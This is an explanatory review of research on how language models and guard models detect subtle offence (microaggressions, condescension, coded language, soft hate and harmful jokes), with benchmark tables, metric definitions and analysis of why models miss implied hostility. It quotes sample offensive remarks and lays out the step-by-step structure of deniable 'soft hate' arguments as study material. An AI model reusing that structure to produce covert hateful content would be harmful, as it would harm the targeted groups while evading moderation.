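# Why the strongest language models still miss subtle offensiveness in text, and how accuracy scores hide it

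## What makes a text subtly offensive, and how is a model tested on it?

Offensive language detection uses software to decide whether a text insults, demeans or threatens somebody. The earliest software used keyword lists. Later came classifiers that learn from labelled examples, and then large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models recognise slurs and open threats fairly well, but they do worse when a reader has to infer the offence. How much worse depends on the model, the language and the test.

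"You're an idiot" is offensive because of one word, and a dictionary would be enough to catch it. "Did you get this job because you're pregnant?" contains no such word, and it becomes small talk if "pregnant" is replaced with "bilingual". To see why the question offends, a reader has to know that employers should hire on merit and that pregnancy is not a qualification, infer that the speaker is hinting at an undeserved favour, and recognise that women at work have heard this hint before. The question comes from a corpus of social media posts that Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues (2019) compiled in *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild*, and *FOMO* (2021), a study of document search in lawsuits, quotes it as a sample.

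Explicit offence is stated in the words themselves, through slurs, profanity aimed at someone, or open threats. Subtle (or implicit) offence is offence the reader must infer, because no single word in the text expresses it. This inference takes people extra time. *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages* (Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues, 2023) reports that a trained annotator took an average of 30 seconds to annotate an explicit hateful message and about a minute and a half for an implicit or subtle one.

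### The main kinds

A stereotype ties a group to some bad trait, such as crime, often by taking the trait for granted instead of asserting it. Back-handed compliments do this too. *COLD* (Palmer, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes a pattern of the form "X is [adjective] for a [group]". Calling a colleague "punctual for a [group]", for example, implies that people in that group are late. Irony, as this literature uses the term, covers sarcasm, humour and satire that demean a group while the literal words are neutral or even friendly.

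A microaggression is a slight, often unintended, that conveys a demeaning assumption about a person's group. The standard account, *Racial Microaggressions in Everyday Life* (Sue, Capodilupo and colleagues, 2007), calls such slights "brief and commonplace" and counts them whether or not the speaker meant harm. One of its examples, reprinted by the Atlanta newspaper AJC, is "Where are you from?", said to Asian Americans or Latino Americans on the assumption that they were born abroad. The same question is harmless between two students in their first week. A post may also describe a microaggression that its writer suffered. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) presents a language model that separates such posts from those that commit one.

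Condescension is similar in that it is often unconscious, but its tone is pity or kindness. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos, 2026) uses a collection of news excerpts that divides condescension into seven types. The writer may pose as a saviour, offer a shallow solution to a deep hardship, speak as an authority on how other people should escape poverty, make an assumption about the group, describe its troubles with a poetic metaphor, express flowery compassion, or praise hardship as beautiful. In a typical example, a businessman asks families with something to spare why they don't adopt a poor family. The appeal isn't hostile, and many readers would take it for generosity.

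Coded language consists of words, numbers or symbols with a second meaning that insiders know, such as a hashtag that abbreviates a supremacist slogan. Unlike the previous kinds, it requires the reader to know a fact rather than infer attitudes. A reader who doesn't know what the hashtag stands for sees only an odd string of letters.

Soft hate is polite, reasoned-sounding argument that leads the reader to a hostile conclusion about a group. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) analyze it in *SoftHateBench* using a model from argumentation theory. The reader sees a commonplace, such as "groups that increase crime harm the community," and a claim that applies it, such as "[group] increase crime in our town." The reader then infers, unprompted, that [group] harm our community, adds the rule of thumb that whatever causes harm should be controlled, and concludes that [group] should be expelled. The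 writer can deny that conclusion because they never wrote it. The written part can be even milder. One text in the benchmark says only that public institutions often ban clothing tied to a religious ideology, and that several have rejected a garment that women of one faith wear.

These kinds overlap, and one remark can be ironic, coded and stereotyping at once. Researchers also define subtle offence differently. Su and colleagues class irony and coded language as "hard" hate, together with slurs, because, they argue, an indirect attack is still recognisable as abuse, whereas "soft" hate passes for common sense. A model's scores on "implicit" and "soft" hate therefore measure different abilities, even though both kinds of hate fall under subtle offence.

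### Implicit, subtle, offensive, hateful

Ocampo and colleagues argue that "implicit" and "subtle" describe different properties, though most work on detection treats them as near-synonyms. They call a message implicit when its hateful meaning goes beyond the literal words, through irony, metaphor or an inference left to the reader. They call it subtle when the delivery is elusive, through conditionals, negations, roundabout phrasing or word order, while the literal meaning still counts. A message can therefore be explicit and subtle, as in their example of a slur placed in a long sentence in which the writer modestly admits to knowing little about American law. It can also be implicit and blunt, as when a writer uses no hateful words but jokes about being unable to tell a part of Florida from an African country.

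The distinction between implicit and subtle offence is real but hard to apply. When four annotators with linguistic training tried it on samples from seven existing datasets, most of their disagreements came from confusing the two. Of the 11,247 hateful messages in the finished collection, 1,238 were implicit and only 260 were subtle in this narrow sense. Using "subtle" broadly, for any offence the reader must infer, therefore makes little difference to the totals.

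The line between offence and hate speech matters more, because it changes the right answer to a test question. Palmer and colleagues use "offensive language" for hate speech, abuse, insults, profanity and anything else that triggers a negative reaction in at least some readers. Ocampo and colleagues, following Meta's policy, define hate speech more narrowly, as a direct attack on people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. They exclude criticism of immigration policy. "You're an idiot" is therefore offensive but not hate speech. The question about the pregnant colleague is also offensive, but people will disagree about whether it is hate speech. The annotation rules of *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, include a warning that hate speech can overlap with violent or offensive language, but that plenty of offensive language is not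 hate speech.

A text can also contain an offensive word without being offensive. Members of a group sometimes use a slur among themselves to show solidarity, and Palmer and colleagues built part of their dataset from such reclaimed slurs because detection software often flags them.

### *Latent Hatred* and its categories

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, credits Waseem and colleagues with dividing abusive language into explicit and implicit in 2017. The field lacked data on implicit abuse because researchers had mostly gathered hateful posts by searching for hateful words. In two widely used Twitter datasets, about 70% or more of the hateful posts contain an expletive.

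ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, collected 4.7 million tweets posted from 2015 to 2017. The tweets came from the three most-followed Twitter accounts in each of the eight largest ideological clusters of US hate groups, as listed by the Southern Poverty Law Center. They kept tweets with words typical of each ideology, then removed any that an existing classifier labelled offensive or that contained a term from two lists of swear words and slurs, so the remaining tweets were ones a keyword filter would let through. Expletives occur in 3.2% of the hateful tweets that remained.

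Crowd workers then sorted about 19,100 tweets by majority vote of three, labeling 933 as explicit hate, 4,909 as implicit hate and 13,291 as not hateful. Their agreement stayed below 30% when they tried to sort the implicit tweets further, so three trained research assistants took over. The assistants discarded some tweets as not hateful and sorted 4,153 into six categories. Few tweets fell under threats, irony or inferiority, so the team added tweets picked out by a classifier and posts from two other datasets to those categories.

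| Category of implicit hate | What it covers | Tweets at first | Tweets after topping up |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | A minority's supposed privilege; the majority as the real victim | 1,455 | 1,538 |
| Incitement | Displays of in-group power; praise of hate groups and their ideologies | 1,176 | 1,269 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Bad traits pinned on a group; denial of historical crimes | 1,032 | 1,133 |
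| Inferiority | One group as lesser, including comparisons with animals or disease | 241 | 863 |
| Irony | Sarcasm, humour or satire at a group's expense | 134 | 797 |
| Threats and intimidation | Hints at lost rights, lost opportunities or harm | 57 | 666 |
| Other | | 58 | 80 |

The full corpus holds 22,584 tweets, 6,346 of which are in this table. For each of those 6,346, two annotators named the target group and wrote out the implied statement in a plain sentence. In one tweet, the writer asks how the addressee's home country is doing and adds that people come here because they could not build the same there. One annotator wrote that this implies [group] are incompetent. These annotations record what a reader has to infer from thousands of texts, and they are probably the most useful part of the dataset.

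Two features of the corpus limit what a score on it can mean. Irony made up 3% of the implicit hate in the tweets the researchers first collected but nearly 13% in the published set, so an average score over the whole set depends on a mix of categories that they chose. Also, the people who wrote the tweets were mostly committed extremists on one platform in one country. The six categories cover 98.6% of the implicit hate in that sample, but the sample is a poor source of condescension or well-meant microaggressions.

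### From one text to a score

In the usual test, a researcher gives the model a text and a prompt, the model returns one of two answers, and a script compares that answer with the gold label, the one the test counts as correct. Su and colleagues print their prompt, in which they tell the model to act as a content-moderation system and list what to look for (discrimination against identifiable groups, threats, slurs, calls for exclusion or loss of rights). The model must answer with the single word "hateful" if any of it is present and "safe" otherwise. They forbid explanations, so the score doesn't show whether the model gave a right answer for a bad reason.

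The gold label is usually a majority vote of human annotators, so it doesn't record any doubts they had. In the condescension data, each excerpt has a grade from 0 to 4, and the test counts excerpts graded 2 or higher as condescending and the rest as not condescending.

All the common measures come from counting four outcomes. Xiang and colleagues tested BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they had trained further for the purpose, on 1,046 excerpts, of which 105 were condescending. Their published precision and recall imply these counts:

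| | Condescending (gold label) | Not condescending (gold label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 52 | 40 | 92 |
| Model passes it | 53 | 901 | 954 |
| Total | 105 | 941 | 1,046 |

- Recall is the share of truly offensive texts that the model flags: 52 of 105, or 49.5%. Su and colleagues report the same quantity under the name "Hate Success Rate".
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 52 of 92, or 56.5%.
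- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that the model wrongly flags: 40 of 941, or 4.3%.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 52 plus 901, out of 1,046, or 91.1%.

Harmless excerpts outnumber condescending ones nine to one, so even a false alarm rate of 4.3% makes 40 of the 92 flags wrong.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low. It is 0.53 for the condescending class and 0.95 for the harmless class, where "not condescending" is treated as the label to find. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.74, so the 105 condescending excerpts together count as much as the 941 others. Accuracy counts every excerpt equally, so a program that answered "not condescending" every time would score 90.0% on this test, though its macro-F1 would be 0.47.

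### Who relies on the answers

Online platforms are the obvious users, and they can buy the judgement as a service. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) examines commercial services of this kind, which miss some hateful posts and flag some harmless ones. Platforms can also run a guard model, which is a model trained specifically to classify text as safe or harmful. Current examples are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which companies use to screen chatbot conversations as well as posts. Sometimes the verdict goes to the writer instead of a moderator. ElSherief and colleagues point to Instagram, where users see a warning that their post has been flagged as offensive and a prompt to reconsider publishing it. Xiang and colleagues suggest a similar use for detecting condescension, to help writers who do not notice their own tone.

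Platforms often need more than a yes or no answer, because their rules frequently depend on what the author intended, as *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* points out. Detection models are typically not designed to capture intent. Research has also been slow to address the harder texts. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025, of which 55.4% used language models or the closely related transformer classifiers and 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate.

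## How much worse do the strongest models do on subtle offence?

To measure the gap, a test must give the same model overt and subtle texts with the same prompt and score the two kinds separately. Only a few published tests do this, and their results vary widely. In one, GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025, detected 92% of overtly hateful posts but about half of the texts that made the same point most indirectly. In another, GPT-5.2, a stronger model from December 2025, detected 90% of openly harmful English jokes and 88% of covertly harmful ones. The tests define "subtle" differently, which probably explains much of the variation.

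### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024), in *Please note that I'm just an AI*, asked sixteen language models whether posts from a corpus of Reddit, Twitter and hate site content were offensive. They used two sets from the corpus, a general hate speech set with 2,407 offensive posts and 1,940 inoffensive ones, and a microaggression set with 95 offensive posts and 87 inoffensive ones.

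GPT-4, a 2023 model, flagged 89% of the offensive posts in the hate speech set and 81% of the offensive microaggressions, averaged over three wordings of the question. Its precision was nearly the same on both (87% and 86%). The test has so few microaggressions that the eight-point gap amounts to about eight posts. But the hate speech set contains some stereotypes and other subtle material, so the comparison may understate the gap between subtle and overt offence.

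Weaker models showed no consistent pattern. Mistral-7B found 59% of the hate speech and 66% of the microaggressions, while OPT-IML-30B found 67% and 61%. Most of the sixteen models did about as well as, or worse than, a program that always gives the more common answer. The gap between a model's two scores means little when the model can't do the easier task.

Sorting texts into "overt" and "subtle" also hides differences in how subtle the texts are. *ImpScore* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead measures implicitness on a scale, as the distance between a sentence's literal meaning and what the speaker means by it. "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" can be the same complaint as the explicit "You are talking too loudly", but the listener has to work it out.

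To compute the score, an existing language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers. One learned matrix extracts from it a vector *s* for the literal meaning, and another extracts a vector *p* for the intended meaning. A third matrix, *T*, moves *p* into the same space as *s*. The implicitness score is then

*I* = 1 − cos(*s*, *pT*)

The score is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The researchers trained the matrices on 112,580 pairs, each with one implicit and one explicit sentence, and applied a penalty whenever the implicit sentence did not score at least 0.5 higher than the explicit one. On pairs held back from training, the implicit sentence scored higher 95% of the time. In a study with ten people, the score ranked sentences nearly as well as the participants did.

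Wang and colleagues then took the hateful texts from three datasets, divided them into eight bands by score, and asked GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B whether each text was problematic. They also ran the texts through OpenAI's moderation service. In two of the datasets, all three systems flagged fewer texts as the score rose, and very few in the highest bands. Detection also declined in the third dataset, but the two language models improved again in the top band, where the researchers think the texts were too alike to be a fair sample.

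The scale may partly measure length, because the implicit sentences used to train it averaged 110 characters and the explicit ones 67. Still, if the decline is real, the same model will show a small gap on a test made of broad hints and a large gap on one made of faint hints.

### From open hate to polite argument

Su and colleagues built that gradation into their benchmark of soft hate. They started with 4,745 hateful posts from six existing datasets, which they call the hard tier. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model from August 2025, then wrote three soft versions of each, all meant to support the same hostile conclusion:

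- **Soft:** a commonplace and a claim about the group, with the conclusion left to the reader.
- **Group disguised:** the same text with an indirect reference in place of the group's name.
- **Hostility disguised:** a chatty social media post that hints at the conclusion and denies any ill will.

The benchmark's text about bans on a religious garment, for instance, began as a post whose writer would have burned the garment. The next version mentions only "that faith", and the last begins by denying any objection to personal beliefs. Since all the texts in a family have the same target, differences between tiers should come mostly from how the hostility is expressed. The hard tier contains some irony and coded language because Su and colleagues count these as hard hate.

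The table shows the percentage of texts in each tier that each model flagged as hateful. The years are when the models were released.

| Model | Hard | Soft | Group disguised | Hostility disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
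| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 93.5 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 94.8 | 64.6 | 40.8 | 30.4 |
| ShieldGemma-2B, guard model (2024) | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, guard model (2024) | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, guard model (2025) | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| Average of three older classifiers | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |

GPT-5-mini loses 21 points when the hostility moves from the wording into the argument, and another 21 when the text stops naming the group. Adding disclaimers makes no further difference. DeepSeek-V3.1 does much worse, although it wrote the soft texts, and flags barely a third of even the plainest ones. GPT-5-mini was a cheaper version of OpenAI's main model at the time, and Su and colleagues tested no flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these figures provide little direct evidence about the strongest models of 2025.

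The way the researchers selected the texts also widened the gap. They kept a post for the hard tier only if more than seven of 11 detection models flagged it, and several of those models, including Qwen3-4B and Llama Guard, are also in the table. For the soft tiers, they discarded drafts that two other classifiers rated as hateful. This selection removed overt posts that are difficult to detect from the hard tier and texts that are easy to detect from the soft tiers.

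GPT-5-mini wasn't one of the 11 detectors, and its score on the hard tier seems roughly accurate. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used it to label several thousand machine-written texts that people had already judged, without a filter of this kind. The model caught 91.8% of the hateful texts and passed 270 as harmless, but it also flagged 748 harmless ones. Since it tended to flag too much on that material, a general reluctance to flag is unlikely to explain its misses on soft hate. Some of those misses may not be errors, though, because annotators who checked a sample accepted only 64% of the texts with disguised hostility as soft hate.

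Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, which are small enough to run on a laptop, flagged slightly more of the plain soft texts than GPT-5-mini did. This part of the test contains no harmless texts, so we can't tell whether the small models recognise more soft hate or just flag more of everything.

Su and colleagues also tested three of the larger models on a version that included harmless texts, built the same way but around a friendly conclusion. GPT-5-mini classified 72.6% of that mixed set correctly, DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3% and GPT-OSS-20B 55.1%. On *Latent Hatred*, the corpus of extremists' tweets, the same models got 81.1%, 76.3% and 76.6%. On HateCheck, a collection of short constructed test sentences, they got 95.1%, 94.6% and 92.8%. These comparisons are rough because accuracy depends on each dataset's mix of harmful and harmless texts. But all three models do much worse on the tweets, which people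 wrote, than on HateCheck, so machine-written text isn't the only source of difficulty.

Guard models, which specialise in this kind of work, did no better. Llama Guard 3 1B, the smallest of the three, found 71% of the hard posts but only 0.6% of the texts with disguised hostility, or about 28 out of 4,745. ShieldGemma-2B did about as well as the general models on plain soft hate but found only 10.7% of the disguised texts.

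The comparison puts the guard models at a disadvantage in two ways. They are all small, with one to four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They also received only the text, whereas the general models got a prompt that told them to flag calls for exclusion and loss of rights. That prompt may explain some of the difference, because a guard model applies the policy it was trained on, and soft hate is written to comply with such policies.

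Qwen3Guard-4B, by contrast, flagged 28% of the soft texts that name the group and 71% of those that refer to it indirectly, a higher share than it flagged of the hard posts. Su and colleagues take this as a sign of greater sensitivity to coded references. The model might also be flagging indirect descriptions of people whatever the text says about them. Ruling that out would require testing it on harmless texts with the same phrasing.

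The drop in recall also depends on the target of the hostility. Between the hard posts and the plain soft ones, GPT-5-mini's recall fell from 97% to 85% for texts about gay and lesbian people, from 92% to 78% for women, and from 83% to 64% for the working class. For "elites" it fell from 73% to 20%. That category is tiny (its percentages are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests about 30 texts), and many people wouldn't call contempt for elites hate speech. Still, the result fits a pattern across the models, in which the hardest subjects were politics and social class, where hostile texts look most like ordinary arguments about policy.

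### Jokes in English and Arabic

A polite argument for excluding a group is only one kind of subtle offence, and perhaps the hardest to detect. In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) tested models on jokes instead. Their collection includes 3,000 written jokes, 2,000 in English and 1,000 in Arabic. Seven annotators labelled each joke safe or harmful, and each harmful joke explicit or implicit, with the final labels decided by majority vote. The annotators agreed 92% of the time on whether a joke was harmful and 86% of the time on whether the harm was explicit.

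The guidelines describe explicit harm as obvious at once, for example through profanity, and implicit harm as requiring inference or cultural knowledge to recognise. In one implicitly harmful joke, a man says his wife is like treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. The English set has 802 implicit, 281 explicit and 917 safe jokes, and the Arabic set has 274 implicit, 180 explicit and 546 safe jokes.

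The researchers asked each model whether a joke contained anything sensitive, offensive, inappropriate or harmful to anyone, and told it to answer yes or no with a brief reason. The table shows the percentage of harmful jokes to which each model answered yes.

| Model | English implicit | English explicit | Arabic implicit | Arabic explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | 87.9 | 90.4 | 71.9 | 85.6 |
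| Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) | 65.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 76.4 | 69.4 | 62.4 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner (Jan 2025) | 75.1 | 83.3 | 43.1 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 78.7 | 79.4 | 47.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (2024) | 82.8 | 95.7 | 55.1 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 30.5 | 46.6 | 41.6 | 56.7 |
| ALLaM-7B, specialised in Arabic (2024) | 88.0 | 98.6 | 92.0 | 98.3 |
| AceGPT-v2-32B, specialised in Arabic (2024) | 68.5 | 91.8 | 22.3 | 22.2 |
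| Jais-13B, specialised in Arabic (2023) | 79.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 |

In English, GPT-5.2's recall is 2.5 points lower on implicitly harmful jokes than on explicitly harmful ones, a difference that could easily be chance with only 281 explicit jokes. In Arabic, the gap is nearly 14 points, because recall is about 5 points lower than in English on explicit harm and 16 points lower on implicit harm.

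That difference isn't due to language alone, because the two sets contain different kinds of joke. The English jokes are mostly puns and "dad jokes", while harmful puns are rarer in the Arabic set, which also spans several dialects. The labels also have a cultural slant, because all seven annotators are native Arabic speakers and five live in the Middle East or North Africa.

In English, both Gemini models find a larger share of the implicit jokes than of the explicit ones, the reverse of what was expected. Gemini 3 Pro finds 65.3% of the implicit jokes and 57.3% of the explicit ones, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. The paper's discussion states the opposite, but the table must be right, because if the two figures were swapped, Gemini 3 Pro could not have reached its overall accuracy of 79.7% even by judging every safe joke correctly. In Arabic, the same model follows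 the usual pattern, finding 47.8% of the implicit jokes and 69.4% of the explicit ones.

The broad definition of harm probably explains much of this reversal. The annotation guidelines treat a joke as harmful if it has a sexual, violent or similar theme that could cause discomfort, even if it demeans nobody. One joke labelled as explicit harm is a pun about genitals. GPT-5.2 noticed the innuendo but judged the joke harmless because it targeted no one. A model can therefore understand an explicit joke and still be marked wrong. Sharshar and colleagues likewise attribute the Gemini results to a mismatch between their definition of harm and the models' safety training. When they read the answers, they found that Gemini 3 Pro often treated harmful jokes as benign humour.

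Other errors do come from missing the implied meaning. In one joke, crossing human DNA with goat DNA gets somebody thrown out of the zoo. The annotators saw a reference to bestiality, but GPT-5.2 labelled it benign wordplay about mixing DNA.

Implicit harm was harder to detect than explicit harm for eight of the ten models in English and nine in Arabic. In English, the gap ranged from under one point for GPT-4o to 23 points for AceGPT. A small gap isn't always a good sign. AceGPT has no gap in Arabic because it misses nearly four fifths of both kinds of harm. ALLaM has a small gap and the highest recall in the Arabic table, but it classifies only 56% of the Arabic jokes correctly because it flags many safe ones.

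### Models released since

The best direct evidence on strong models is about a year old, and none of these comparisons includes a Claude model. Some research from 2026 tests later models but doesn't compare overt and subtle text. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), for example, tests GPT-5.4 on coded language.

*From Triage to Impact* (Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.6 on 1,200 Persian posts. It broke the judgement into seven steps, including deciding whether a post is harmful, naming its target, identifying the tactic, stating the narrative behind the post and rating its severity. Scores generally fell as the steps required more inference.

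One step in the study by Kalhor and colleagues comes close to testing how well models handle subtlety. The models had to pick out the words that showed which tactic a post used (a slur, say, or incitement) and the words that showed which moral value it appealed to or accused the target of violating. The researchers scored each selection from 0 to 100 by how much it overlapped with a reference answer. Grok 4.6 scored 74 on tactics and 56 on moral values, GPT-5.2 scored 63 and 52, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50 and 41. The other five models also did worse on moral values.

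One would expect this if inference remains a weak point, but it doesn't measure how much subtle offence the models miss, because the researchers scored these later steps only on posts already labelled harmful and did not separate overt posts from subtle ones. Another Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, supplied the reference answers, which human annotators checked on a sample of 100 posts.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 on overt versus subtle offence, and the same is probably true of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These models are much stronger in general, but the joke test gives mixed evidence on whether stronger models narrow the gap. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, recall on implicit harm rose from 79% to 88% in English and from 47% to 72% in Arabic. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, released five months apart, it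 fell from 76% to 65% in English and from 62% to 48% in Arabic.

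## Why does offence without offensive words slip through?

Researchers explain these misses in two main ways. The first is that models rely on surface cues. Profanity and the names of certain groups often accompany abuse in training text, so text without such words looks harmless to the models. The second is that models recognise hostility when a text states it but fail to infer it when the text only implies it. Both can be true of the same model, but they need different tests. Researchers test for reliance on surface cues by changing the words while trying to keep the meaning, and for failed inference by keeping the words and supplying the missing meaning.

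### Profanity and group names

Dönmez and colleagues looked for surface cues in the posts they had used to test GPT-4 and 15 other models. They found 1,522 posts that contained a word from a list of profanities, and another 1,043 that contained no listed profanity but did contain a word from a published lexicon of stereotypes. They then compared how often models and human annotators called the posts in each set offensive. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 relied on profanity more than the annotators did, and they missed some of the offensive posts in the stereotype set. OPT-IML-1.3B, a very small model, called almost no posts offensive unless they contained profanity.

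This comparison can't show that the swear words caused the verdicts, because profane posts may also be nastier in other ways. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) edited the words directly, using the constructed sentences of HateCheck. They replaced a swear word with a blank, replaced it with a tag marking where a profanity had been, or added a swear word to the end of a clean sentence. They tested four small general models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Qwen3), the guard model Llama Guard 3, and Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxicity.

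Swear words had their clearest effect on harmless text. Adding one to a harmless sentence caused many false alarms, and more of them in the larger models. Blanking out the swear word in harmless sentences removed most false alarms. Llama Guard 3 was least affected. Some of the new false alarms may be defensible, since a curse after a neutral sentence about a group can sound like contempt for the group.

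The results on hateful text are harder to interpret. Every system detected less hate when the profanity was blanked out, which could reflect the same reliance on cues. But the hateful sentences with "profanity" seem to include HateCheck's sentences with slurs, which may no longer be hateful without the slur. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that blanking changes the correct answer for some sentences. Replacing the profanity with a tag, which at least marks where something rude was, caused much smaller drops.

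Adding profanity to hateful sentences that had none barely changed how well the language models detected them. If the models missed hate mainly because it lacked swear words, detection should have risen. But HateCheck's hateful sentences are mostly blunt, so the models may have had little room to improve. Adding profanity to subtle texts would be a better test, but the study did not try it.

Ye and colleagues also ran the models, without edits, on REACT, a dataset of texts about several target groups in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans. The four general models found 80% to 96% of the hateful texts with profanity and 57% to 77% of those without. Perspective found 60% and 13%, respectively. Human annotators agreed with each other almost equally often on both kinds (95% and 92%). Some of the texts without profanity take hardly any inference to understand, such as one saying that there is no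 place for [group] in the country. If models miss sentences like that one, reliance on surface cues is a better explanation than difficulty with inference.

Group names can also mislead a model. The BERT classifier that ElSherief and colleagues trained on their tweets flagged too many harmless tweets that mentioned a minority, and it tended to classify any discussion of diversity as white grievance. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found a similar problem in the later models LLaMA-2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which flagged harmless texts about sensitive groups and topics, such as news reports of attacks on a minority. GPT-3.5 did not have this problem.

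GPT-5-mini's recall on soft hate fell from 70% to 49% once the text stopped naming the group. Most of that drop could come from not knowing who the text is about, rather than from reliance on the same cue. Annotators who checked a sample for Su and colleagues could identify the target in only 76% of the texts that don't name the group, against nearly all of those that do. If GPT-5-mini had kept its 70% detection rate on texts with a recognisable target and flagged none of the others, its recall would have been about 53%.

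### The argument that the reader completes

The table names the parts of Su and colleagues' example about crime, most of which the reader has to supply.

| Part | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value | Groups that increase crime harm the community. | Writer |
| Claim about the group | [Group] increase crime in our town. | Writer |
| Premise | [Group] harm our community. | Reader |
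| Rule | If something causes harm, it should be controlled. | Reader |
| Conclusion | [Group] should be expelled. | Reader |

The reader's two steps, to the premise and then to the conclusion, are defeasible: they seem plausible, but new information can overturn them. Crime figures might refute the claim, for instance. The last step also doesn't strictly follow, because someone could accept that harm should be controlled and still think the answer is better policing. A moderator has to see where this reasoning leads, even without accepting any of it.

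To find out where models fail, Su and colleagues had three small ones (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B) judge each text alone, then with the missing premise, then with the missing rule as well. Detection rose at each step for every model and every degree of disguise. The gains were largest for texts with disguised hostility, where Qwen3-4B's recall rose from 23.0% to 92.4% with the premise and to 94.2% with both. The researchers conclude that models fail mainly because they don't complete the inference, not because they can't recognise hate.

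The jump is striking, but the premise supplies much more than a logical step. "[Group] harm our community" is already a hostile generalisation, and it names a group that the disguised text leaves unnamed. If the researchers kept their standard prompt here, under which any hateful content makes the answer "hateful", a model could get the right answer from the premise alone. Qwen3-4B's 92.4% is very close to the 93.5% it scored on openly hateful posts, as one would expect if it was doing that. The neutrally worded rule added less than two points, although by then there was little room for improvement.

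Another, smaller problem is that the researchers used Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B to help score the candidate arguments when building the benchmark, and the scoring favoured steps that those models could easily predict. This may have made the added premises unusually easy for them. But Llama 3.2 3B, which wasn't used in the scoring, also improved, so this can't fully explain the gains.

The simplest control would be to show the model the premise without the text. If it flags about 92% of bare premises, the experiment provides little evidence about inference. Another control would be to add the rule without the premise. The rule doesn't mention the group, so any gain would have to come from the model connecting the rule to the text.

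A third control could use the harmless arguments that Su and colleagues built in the same way around friendly conclusions. The model would see one argument and two premises, one hostile and one friendly, and choose the one that follows. Since both premises would appear every time, hostile wording alone would not reveal the answer. A model that chose well but still labelled soft hate as safe would be able to make the inference but would not be making it unprompted.

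### When the model has to supply the missing step

Researchers can also avoid giving the model a hostile sentence by asking it to write the missing step itself. *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2024) tested this on implicit misogyny, using 1,120 Italian Facebook comments and 2,409 English messages. One prompt asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B only for a verdict. The other two asked them, before giving a verdict, to write either the assumption behind the message or its claim and "warrant", the statement that connects the claim to its support. The table shows the percentage of messages each model called misogynous when the prompt contained no worked examples.

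| Model and prompt | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, verdict only | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, assumption first | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, claim and warrant first | 55.7 | 45.2 |
| Mistral 7B, verdict only | 5.0 | 31.9 |
| Mistral 7B, assumption first | 5.0 | 25.9 |
| Mistral 7B, claim and warrant first | 34.6 | 37.4 |

Llama's recall fell whenever it had to spell out the hidden meaning, but the English figures are a poor guide to its reasoning. It often refused to answer in English, and the researchers counted refusals as misses. When they asked it for an assumption, it usually gave only a verdict. The Italian result with claim and warrant, where recall fell by only three points, is more informative because Llama never refused in Italian.

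Mistral's recall in Italian rose from 5% to 35% with the same prompt. It often asked for more context, which also counted as a miss, so the increase may only mean that it gave a verdict more often. Every message in the test was misogynous, so the results don't show whether it would have flagged harmless comments too.

The models' written answers are more revealing than their scores. Muti and colleagues read 300 outputs from the better-performing set-ups and found that the models failed to state the implied assumption 68% of the time in Italian and 50% in English. In English, 37% of the correct verdicts were based on a wrong explanation. Models also sometimes described the misogynous meaning accurately and then answered that the message was not misogynous.

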